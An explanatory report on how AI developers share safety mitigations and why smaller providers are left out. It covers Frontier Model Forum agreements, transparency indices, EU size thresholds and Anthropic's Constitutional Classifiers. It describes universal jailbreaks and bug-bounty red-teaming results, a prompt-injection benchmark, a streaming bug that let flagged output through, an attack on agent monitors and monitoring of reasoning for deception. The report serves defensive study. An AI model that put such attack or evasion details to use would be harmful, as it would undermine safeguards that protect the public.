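# How AI developers share safety mitigations with each other, and what keeps smaller providers out

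## What developers share, and why competitors would share it

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, compete for the same customers and face many of the same safety problems. Someone who wants help making a chemical weapon can try one company's chatbot after another, and a trick that gets past one model's refusals may work on the next model too. Developers therefore share some of what they learn about preventing misuse, through published reports, confidential agreements, alliances, free software, and documents that laws require them to publish. How much a company can learn this way depends a good deal on its size.

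A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the harm of a model's misuse or misbehaviour. It can act in training (leaving dangerous laboratory protocols out of the training data), in deployment, or on the security of the model itself (protecting the file of trained parameters from theft). A safeguard is a mitigation that acts on a finished model or service, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, or watching accounts for abuse. A best practice is a mitigation, or a method for choosing and testing one, that experienced practitioners broadly agree is the best they have. The field is young, so the label should be used with care, and several titles in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* begin with "emerging" or "preliminary". The Forum is the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all work on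 frontier models (those at or near the highest capability of their time).

### Four kinds of material

Principles set out what a developer should aim for and when it should act. One example is the Forum's February 2025 brief on thresholds for safety frameworks (developers' published policies on which capabilities call for which mitigations). Procedures describe how to do a particular job. For example, a Forum brief from June 2026 covers securing AI agents, which are models that take actions on a computer as well as answering questions. Test data and attack examples are more concrete still. They include sets of harmful questions for checking whether a model refuses, and the text of jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its safeguards should have stopped. Developers can also share working software or whole models. The usual example is a safety classifier, a separate model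 that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful.

Safety principles are easy and harmless to share, but a company that adopts one still has to do nearly all the work of putting it into practice. A new jailbreak is far more useful to a company's safety team, but it is just as useful to an attacker. Security researchers call the risk that spreading true information will help someone do harm an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* includes a plan to develop and share tools and resources that are too sensitive to release publicly for this reason. Some of the most practical material therefore goes only to those admitted to closed channels.

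### Who counts as a smaller provider

A provider, the term used in EU law, is a company that places a model on the market. It is usually also the model's developer. A smaller provider offers a general-purpose model, either its own or one it has adapted, but lacks the staff, revenue or computing power of the largest developers. EU law sets its own threshold for smaller companies, based on headcount and finances.

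| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized enterprise (SME) | under 250 | up to €50 million | up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap, Commission definition of May 2025 | under 750 | up to €150 million | up to €129 million |
| Small mid-cap, provisional deal of June 2026 on other EU laws | under 1,000 | up to €200 million | up to €172 million |

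The European Commission's *SME definition* gives the size ceilings for SMEs. Small mid-caps are a newer category for firms that have outgrown those ceilings, defined in the European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025). The category matters for AI because the EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law-firm alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the final text defines both categories and extends to small mid-caps the relief that SMEs already had, such as simplified technical documentation and proportionate penalties. PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* traces the mid-cap definition in the Commission's proposal to the 2025 Recommendation, which has lower ceilings. The higher ceilings belong to a separate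 package that covers, among other laws, the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, as Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) explains. A parliamentary committee has backed that package, and the full Parliament is due to vote on it in the autumn, according to MLex's *New 'small mid-cap company' category backed by EU lawmakers in committee* (2026).

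These tests cover staff and money, but not computing power or what the model can do. A company must stay under the staff limit, but it needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, on turnover and balance sheet. An independent start-up with 120 employees, €15 million in turnover and €900 million of investors' cash in the bank is therefore an SME, because its turnover is below €50 million, even though its balance sheet is about twenty times the limit. It can spend the cash on rented computing power and train a strong model. A firm with far less money can take an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and offer an adapted version. A firm inside a larger group may have to count the group's staff and turnover as well, so a big company cannot rely on making its AI arm an SME by incorporating it separately.

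An SME may therefore need the same mitigations as a frontier developer and have three people to build them.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) distinguishes three activities that discussions of AI safety often treat as one.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
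|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Among all participants | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | The company's own teams, affected parties |

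If a developer finds a new jailbreak in its own testing and explains it to rivals, that is information sharing. If a customer later uses the jailbreak to extract weapons instructions, and the event meets a legal definition of an incident, notifying the authority is incident reporting. Closing the customer's account and repairing the filter are incident response.

The Frontier Model Forum wants the three kept apart because sharing depends on trust. A company that expects a disclosure to bring a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss will disclose less, so the Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. It would generally leave near misses and other early warnings to voluntary channels. The worry is reasonable, but it also suits the Forum's members, who would be the ones reporting. Under a narrow legal definition of an incident, they would decide for themselves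 what outsiders learn about near misses. The distinction is useful even if one rejects the Forum's policy. In slides with the same title for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Forum adds that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. Its own channel, a voluntary agreement that its members signed in March 2025, is information sharing in the strict sense.

### What a pool is worth

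Defences are expensive to find, but once one company has paid for the search, any other company can use the result without leaving less for the first.

A hypothetical example shows how much developers could gain by sharing. Suppose there are 100 types of attack, and each of six developers knows a random 30 of them, independently of the others. The probability that one developer doesn't know a given type is 0.7, so the probability that none of the six knows it is 0.7⁶, or about 0.12. If the six pool their lists, they can expect to cover about 88 types, nearly three times as many as each knew alone, while a seventh developer outside the pool would still know only 30.

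Most of this gain comes from the first few members. Two members cover 51 attack types and three cover about 66, while the sixth adds only five. Admitting the seventh developer would raise the pool from 88 types to about 92, so the six would gain between three and four types and the newcomer would gain about 62. If the newcomer were a small company that knew only 10 types, it would gain 79 from a straight swap, and the six would gain roughly one.

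Developers read the same papers and presumably try the obvious attacks first, so their lists will overlap more than independent draws would. Suppose that 20 of each developer's 30 types are known to all six, and that only the other 10 are independent draws from the remaining 80. The pool then covers 20 + 80 × (1 − 0.875⁶), or about 64 types, instead of the 88 that full independence would give. With 25 types in common, it covers about 50. With all 30 in common, members gain nothing from the pool, though they would gain a lot from a newcomer with a different list. Developers can find out the real overlap only by comparing lists, but they would like to know it before they agree to share.

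The sum also overstates the benefit of pooling because it equates knowing about an attack with having a defence against it. The recipient still has to build the fix, check that it works on its own model, and make sure it does not block too many harmless requests.

### When firms share and when they free-ride

Two decades ago, economists studied whether members of an information-sharing group would contribute to it. The US government was then encouraging industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange information about security threats and defences.

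Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms. Firm 1 spends an amount x₁ on security. Firm 2 spends x₂ and passes on a fraction θ₂ of the resulting knowledge. Firm 1 then chooses x₁ to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

P is the probability of a breach, which falls as either argument rises, and L₁ is what a breach would cost the firm. In the simplest version of the model, a euro's worth of knowledge from the partner reduces that probability as much as a euro of the firm's own spending. A firm that would have spent x₁* alone now spends x₁* − θ₂x₂ and is just as safe.

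In an illustrative case, two firms would each spend 10 on protection if they worked alone. If both share half of what they know, each gets the same protection by spending about 6.7, because it receives knowledge worth 3.3 from the other. If firm 1 then stops sharing while firm 2 continues, firm 2 receives nothing and goes back to spending 10, while firm 1 receives 5 and needs to spend only 5. Firm 1 saves another 1.7 by withholding, and firm 2 has the same incentive. If both stop sharing, both spend 10 again.

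Gordon and colleagues derive the same pattern for a broader class of cases. Total costs fall if an outside body can enforce sharing at no cost, but firms that each choose how much to share end up sharing nothing. This is because a firm that learns from its partner spends less on its own research, and then has less to teach in return.

Even with enforcement, each firm ignores how its spending benefits its partner, so the two together spend less than would be best. Security can even get worse. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives shared knowledge cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from about 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. An AI developer in that position might cut back on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own model) because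 it gets other companies' findings for free.

Gordon and colleagues deliberately assumed that a breach at one firm brings the other no extra profit. Where it does, the other firm has a further reason to keep its defences to itself. The evidence they had was consistent with a pessimistic view of sharing. In a 2002 survey they cite, which did not establish companies' reasons, about 48 per cent of respondents said that their company notified no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 per cent notified an ISAC.

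*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) takes customers into account and reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, two competing firms choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt a firm, because news of its weaknesses can leak and frighten its customers. This worry had some basis. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services claimed that CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, and it cut ties with the centre. But sharing can also raise demand, because customers who know that the firms cooperate on security have more confidence in the products and buy more of them. Neither firm shares anything without this effect, but if it is positive, both share some information voluntarily, and when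 one shares more, the other shares and invests more too.

In their model, firms also share more when they compete more closely. Firms with near-identical products suffer most from price wars, and joint security work makes those wars less severe, though a competition authority may view that effect less favourably. Larger firms also share more, because a firm that sells more earns more from each improvement. The firms still share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the level that would be best for society is higher still. The incentive to share weakens when shared knowledge lowers a rival's cost of serving each additional customer, because the rival can then cut its prices. This case deserves attention in AI because a safety classifier uses computing power on every request it checks.

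Both papers describe two firms protecting computer systems, so they suggest which conditions to look for in AI but don't predict what AI developers will do. The most important condition is how customers react to a failure. If one company's chatbot gives embarrassing answers, its customers may move to a competitor, which then has no reason to help. But if a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the public would probably lose trust in every developer. Competitors should therefore share information most readily about catastrophic misuse and least readily about everyday failings. Consistent with this, the Frontier Model Forum limits its members' agreement to the most serious and distinctive risks of frontier AI.

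There are theoretical remedies for free-riding. Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing body charge each member for the losses other members suffer, and pay each member a fixed sum equal to the losses expected if everyone shared and invested as they should. A member that minimises its own costs then also minimises the group's total costs. The scheme needs an administrator who can verify losses and knows how likely each firm is to suffer a breach, which is hard to arrange when companies hide this information from each other. Gordon and colleagues also mention fees that vary with a member's conduct, subsidised insurance and regulation. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a less coercive mechanism, in which one firm commits to sharing before the other decides, and find that both then share more.

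A smaller provider has a weak case for admission. It has few discoveries to trade, its modest sales give it less to gain from investing in security, and admitting it adds another place from which a dangerous jailbreak could leak. Its best argument is that it could harm the other developers. If the public blames the whole industry when a small company's model causes a disaster, the largest developers have a selfish reason to share their defences with that company without asking for anything in return.

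## Safety practice in public documents

A company that no closed group will admit can still read what its competitors publish, without owing anything in return. Some documents save it more work than others, because developers write most of them for customers, regulators and the press as well as for other safety teams.

### System cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Safety teams at other companies can learn from it which precautions a competitor thought worthwhile. In its system card for o1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, OpenAI described how it monitored that reasoning for signs of deception. The Frontier Model Forum cites this example in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report on its members' practices.

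Developers differ in how fully they describe the same kind of safeguard. OpenAI and Anthropic both filter in two stages, with a check that uses little compute on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one on whatever the first check flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's published account of its first stage, a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether the content concerns biology. An engineer at another company can take the idea from that description, but to build the filter she would also want to know how much traffic the first stage passes on, how the second stage classifies it, and how often the filter blocks a query. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, give all three details for their own filter, whose first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of topics. It passes on 5.5 per cent of traffic, the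 second stage uses a weighted average of two scores, and the filter blocks about one query in 2,000. These figures appear in a research paper, though, which has more room for engineering detail than a system card.

Developers usually publish many test results with a flagship model, but other companies can do little with them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that companies often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. A high refusal score might therefore reflect either a good safeguard or a model that had already seen the questions.

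Many models are released without published safety results. The research company SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine large Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to Прайм's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of a Reuters story. SemiAnalysis found published safety results tied to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6 per cent), and only nine had such results by launch day. The company points out that China's mandatory rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess what a frontier model could do if misused.

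Independent testing fills part of the gap. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a public tracker that puts models from different companies through the same 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In one benchmark, testers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to process. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. A developer can see from these results whose defence is worth studying, but still depends on Google having published a description of it.

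### Safety frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Since the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, twenty companies have promised to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025.

METR's staff looked for nine elements in each framework and quoted the relevant passages. All twelve companies described mitigations for deployed models, some form of accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered the protection of trained parameters against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine named conditions for halting deployment, and eight named conditions for halting development. Seven committed to testing for a model's full capabilities, and thresholds mean little without such tests. METR recorded whether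 an element was present, so a vague sentence on accountability counted the same as a detailed procedure.

A company that copies another developer's thresholds still has most of the work to do. For biological and chemical weapons, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares its models with a world that has no generative AI, and asks whether they would add expected harm on a severe scale. Microsoft distinguishes help for an expert with a PhD from help for someone with an ordinary science education. A small company that adopted any of these definitions would have to decide which test result counts as meaningful help, find experts to run the test, and choose the mitigations that follow. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, rely more heavily on benchmark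 scores, which are easier for another company to apply but may be a poor measure of the danger.

Another technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), explains why the Forum's members concentrate on a few extreme risks and how they define thresholds for them. Other reports cover the implementation of safeguards.

Some frameworks have become weaker since METR's comparison. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system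 has begun to erode before governments have put anything durable in its place, although California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. A company that based its policy on one of these frameworks in 2025 may still be committed to a pledge that the original developer has dropped.

The Institute's reviewers also criticize the frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. At Google DeepMind, for example, they could not tell which internal body can stop a launch without the agreement of senior executives. Publishing these decision procedures would help smaller companies, which could easily copy them, and would not help attackers.

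### Reports on misuse and failure

Some developers publish threat-intelligence reports, which describe people they have caught misusing their models. The Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's regular reports on disrupting malicious use among the company's signs of progress. Other developers can learn from these reports what kinds of misuse to look for in their own logs. They will usually learn less about how to detect it, because publishing the signal that exposed one account would show similar users what to change. The reports also cover only the misuse that the company noticed, so readers cannot tell how much it missed.

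Outside reviewers sometimes make developers' failures public. In March 2026 METR reported that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum discloses less about what its members share with each other. In a brief, it says that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it doesn't name any, so non-members can't learn from the brief what they were.

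### Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum

By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports. Five of the briefs have "evaluations" in their titles, and one has "mitigations". Judging by the titles, the Forum has given more advice on assessing whether a model is dangerous than on reducing the danger.

*Frontier Mitigations*, from June 2025, is the main exception. It sorts the members' measures into five families, and it is frank about their weaknesses.

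| Family | Examples | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting what the model knows | Filtering dangerous material out of the training data; removing knowledge after training | Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses; modest further training may restore what the developer removed |
| Shaping how the model behaves | Training on examples of refusal; feedback from people or from other models | A few dozen harmful examples can undo the training; the model may start refusing ordinary medical questions |
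| Detecting misuse and stepping in | Classifiers, human review | Catching more misuse means blocking more harmless requests |
| Controlling access | Checking users' identity; releasing in stages | Attackers may reach a less protected version through users who have special access |
| Supporting other defenders | Sharing information and tools; early-warning systems | Other organisations control the defences that result |

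The chapter on detection is the most practical because the Frontier Model Forum compares several ways to detect harmful content. The simplest is to ask an ordinary language model whether a text is harmful, and the Forum supplies a sample instruction. A company can set this up quickly with an open-weight model, but each request it checks adds cost and delay. A classifier trained for the purpose takes longer to develop but is usually cheaper to run. A linear probe, a simple formula that checks the model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content, is cheaper still, though developers generally have to retrain it for every new model. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases best, but they are slow, and some users will not want strangers reading their conversations.

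A safety team starting from nothing could use this chapter to draw up a shortlist. The chapter does not give the members' own blocking thresholds, their false-alarm rates, or how many people they employ to maintain a classifier. The Forum also leaves out organisational security, governance and safety culture, so the report does not help a team decide who should be responsible for any of this.

### Constitutional Classifiers, from paper to reuse

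The Forum's examples of purpose-trained classifiers include one that Anthropic has described in unusual depth. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed harmful answers to nearly every question in a field. They reasoned that an amateur who wants to make a chemical weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell good ones from bad. A method that works reliably is therefore far more dangerous than one that gets an occasional harmful answer.

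The safeguard begins with a list of rules in plain language, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules allow the model to explain the properties of household chemicals, for example, but forbid it to help anyone purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, adds known and machine-generated jailbreaks, and mixes in harmless material from contractors.

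On this data the team trained two classifiers. One reads what the user writes. The other reads the model's answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ)

which is the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given its first k tokens. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there. The user of a harmless answer can read it as it appears, without waiting for a check at the end.

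Sharma and colleagues tested two versions. The first was a strict prototype built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The attackers had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused many more requests than later versions did.

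The second version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, was meant for everyday use. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the model alone refused 14 per cent of jailbreak attempts, and with the classifiers it refused over 95 per cent. The classifiers also raised refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, about one extra refusal in 260 requests, and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The first version had withstood thousands of hours of human attack, but its effects on refusals and computing needs were too large for everyday use.

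Testers later broke a system of the 2025 type. Cunningham and colleagues gave them eight questions to get the system to answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Four of the attacks worked on all eight questions, and finding one took 27 hours on average.

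Anthropic's engineers responded with three changes. First, they replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges each answer together with the question that produced it. This made the filter harder to fool but increased the compute it needed by about 50 per cent. They then put a lighter classifier in front, so that the exchange classifier had to examine only about a tenth of the traffic. Finally, they replaced the lighter classifier with a linear probe on the guarded model itself. The probe uses numbers that the model has to calculate anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. A probe on this model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

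In the final system the probe watches every conversation. When its score is high enough, it calls in the exchange classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

| System | Computing cost (2025 type = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 type, two classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
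| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The "40x" saving in the paper's abstract is measured against the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. Compared with the 2025 type, the saving is about 29-fold, which is still large. If the earlier figure of 23.7 per cent still applied to that type, the new system would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model.

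Cunningham and colleagues also compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the original paper's 0.38 per cent. But when they ran a 2025-type system themselves, it refused only 0.073 per cent of queries, so most of the apparent improvement came from something other than the new design, perhaps different rules or a different threshold. The last step even raised refusals slightly, from 0.036 per cent to 0.050 per cent.

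The evidence on robustness is weaker than the table suggests. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, and found one high-risk vulnerability. If the system had the same failure rate as the 2025 type, they would have found 3.7 on average, but about 12 per cent of the time they would have found one or none by chance. This calculation assumes that the attempts were independent, which isn't quite true because testers learn as they go. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between rounds. The new system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to show by how much. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

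### What another developer would still have to build

Anthropic's second team had the first team's data, models and colleagues. Another company would have the two papers.

| Part | What Anthropic published | What the other company must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Full constitutions, in an appendix | Rules for its own products and for other dangers |
| Training data | The steps for producing it, with some details held back | A model without refusal training to write the harmful examples, and harmless examples that resemble its own traffic |
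| Classifier | Prompt templates and training formulas | A small language model to train; Anthropic used versions of Claude Haiku and an unnamed internal model |
| Probe | The formula and its main settings | Access to the guarded model's internal calculations, and a new probe for each new model |
| Threshold | The target, a refusal rate of 0.1 per cent on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations | A value that suits its own users |
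| Attack tests | The procedure, the hours spent and the results | Testers, questions, expert grading and a collection of attacks (Anthropic's had about 7,000 exchanges) |
| Running service | A general description | Software that scores an answer as it appears and can stop it at once |

Training a probe requires access to a model's internal calculations. A company that builds its product on an open-weight model has that access because it holds the parameters, but one that rents access to someone else's model usually doesn't, so it would have to use a separate classifier and lose most of the savings.

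The 2025 test shows why the last row of the table matters. The classifier caught a harmful answer, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the answer was flagged. As a result, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. A company could copy the classifier perfectly and still make the same software mistake.

The papers don't include an estimate of how many people a small company would need, but the credits in the second one give some indication. That paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and 15 of them worked on monitoring or infrastructure. Many presumably spent only part of their time on it. Even so, a company with a safety team of three should probably start with a classifier that another developer has released.

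### How outside reviewers score disclosure

Wan and colleagues run the broadest survey of what developers publish. For the 2025 edition, they contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them against 100 indicators. Seven of the 13 submitted their own reports. The researchers gathered the evidence on the other six, partly with AI agents, and checked the agents' findings by hand. This edition was still the current one when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) appeared in October 2026.

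Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. It attributes part of the fall to stricter marking, since it added new indicators and made several old ones harder to meet. But companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for instance, published the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored highest, with 95 points. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each, and according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* they share nothing about the steps they take to reduce risks.

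Company size does not seem to limit disclosure. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs formed the top group, with an average score of 78, though Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Google or Meta. The five Forum members in the survey all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The three leaders sell mainly to other businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask more questions than consumers do.

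The total score is only a rough measure of how much a company discloses about its mitigations. Thirty-four of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, so a company could publish everything about its mitigations and still score poorly.

The Future of Life Institute's index is closer to safety practice and depends more on judgement. The Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire, and organised it under 37 indicators. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. In the information-sharing area, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba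 Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D or a D−.

Anthropic thus leads one ranking and is in the middle group of the other, probably because Wan and colleagues ask so much about training data and computing power. xAI and Mistral do badly in both, which is harder to attribute to the choice of questions. Neither the two teams nor METR tested whether another company could rebuild a safeguard from what its developer had published. To find out, someone would have to give the documents to independent engineers and see what they could build.

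### How much to publish

Sharma and colleagues state that they left out some details to protect their system. The case for withholding material is strongest where an attacker could use it as it stands, such as the wording of a jailbreak that still works, or the questions and model answers in a weapons test. A list of the documents that a developer had removed from its training data would show the people it was trying to stop what to read. A trained classifier is also risky to publish, because an attacker with a copy can practise on it in private, though some developers release theirs anyway.

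Designs and measurements are safer to publish. Cryptographers have long argued that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works, since designs leak anyway and secrecy keeps out the people who would find the mistakes. Knowing that a filter refuses one query in 2,000 helps an attacker very little, but it is very useful to a developer deciding whether to build such a filter. Any team that read about the 128-token error could check its own software for the same fault that day.

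The comparison with cryptography is limited because a classifier has no equivalent of a secret key. The owner of a cipher can publish the method, keep the key secret, and change the key if it leaks. A classifier's blind spots come from its training, so a full account of the training may help readers work out where to look for them.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the weaknesses of the 2025 design, with examples. Anthropic could let them publish these because it already had a replacement, but if a smaller company had built its filter from the 2025 paper, the flaws in its defence were now public. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software usually warn the affected companies before they publish. Here they would have trouble knowing whom to warn, because nobody has to tell Anthropic that they have copied one of its papers.

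Developers who publish their methods also benefit from publication. Anthropic's probes build on a decade of public research, and Cunningham and colleagues note that their training formula closely resembles one that an outside group published in 2025. If everyone had kept such methods private, Anthropic might still be running the more expensive filter.

The danger of helping attackers explains only part of developers' secrecy. Wan and colleagues found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the finished models. Some training data is sensitive for safety reasons, but most of the secrecy on these subjects looks commercial or legal. Developers could publish staffing levels, the cost of a safeguard, and the name of the person who can stop a launch now, since none of these would help someone plan an attack. They could also publish error rates and the failures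 they have already fixed.

Some safety material would help attackers as well as defenders, especially training examples and weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Small companies need this material most because they have the least capacity to produce it themselves. Publishing it would also give it to attackers, so developers can share it only with people they trust.

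## Confidential exchange among the largest developers

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share such material with one another. Disclosure is voluntary. Some of these companies have also tested each other's models directly. Government institutes that test models from several developers could in principle pass lessons from one developer to another.

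### What the agreement covers

Experts and lawyers from the Frontier Model Forum's member firms spent about a year deciding what competitors could tell each other and what legal protection they would need, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meanwhile, the Forum practised sharing information that its members were publishing anyway. It arranged for researchers at the other firms to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's threat-intelligence reports.

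Anything a member shares under the agreement must relate to one of three categories listed in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief.

| Category | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that undermine a frontier model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks; poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model without permission or to manipulate it | Suspected attackers, their methods, technical traces of a cyberattack |
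| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; hacking; a model's ability to act on its own |

All three categories describe problems. A new jailbreak clearly fits, but a member that has built a better filter has to connect it to a category first, which is probably easy because a filter against jailbreaks relates to jailbreaks. Still, the agreement looks more like a warning system than a library of mitigations, and a company that receives only a warning has to devise the mitigation itself.

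The third category is the most awkward commercially. A developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's hacking skills also tells them how good the model is. The rivals have a legitimate need to know, because their own models may soon be able to do the same.

The agreement therefore limits what members may do with the information they receive. The Forum lists nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
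|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attackers and build profiles of them |
| Safe development of models | Change its training methods, for example by generating synthetic data to close a known safety gap |
| Incident response | Prepare countermeasures for particular threats in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design automated tests and red-teaming exercises |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attacks |
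| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring | Improve systems that notice odd behaviour, intruders or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

The Forum explicitly restricts most of these uses to safety and security. A member that receives a jailbreak may train its model to resist it, but presumably may not show it to a rival's customers. Other cases are harder to police. An engineer who reads about a competitor's unreleased model can't forget it if she later joins a product meeting, and the competitor would have trouble proving that the information had influenced a launch date. The Forum has not published the agreement's text, so outsiders can't tell whether members may audit each other or what happens to a member that breaks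 the rules.

The Forum also says little about the legal and technical arrangements behind the exchange, except that they allow candid, confidential sharing while protecting intellectual property and keeping members within antitrust law. The list of uses probably provides much of the legal protection, because it helps members argue that they are exchanging security information and not product plans. The Forum itself gives a practical reason for the narrow scope. It wants to bring together the teams that work on these risks, and it warns that a vague mandate would overwhelm them with reports of little value.

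These arrangements have not removed all the legal doubt. In June 2026, when the agreement was more than a year old, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what they can share under antitrust and export-control law (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

### Following one jailbreak through the Forum

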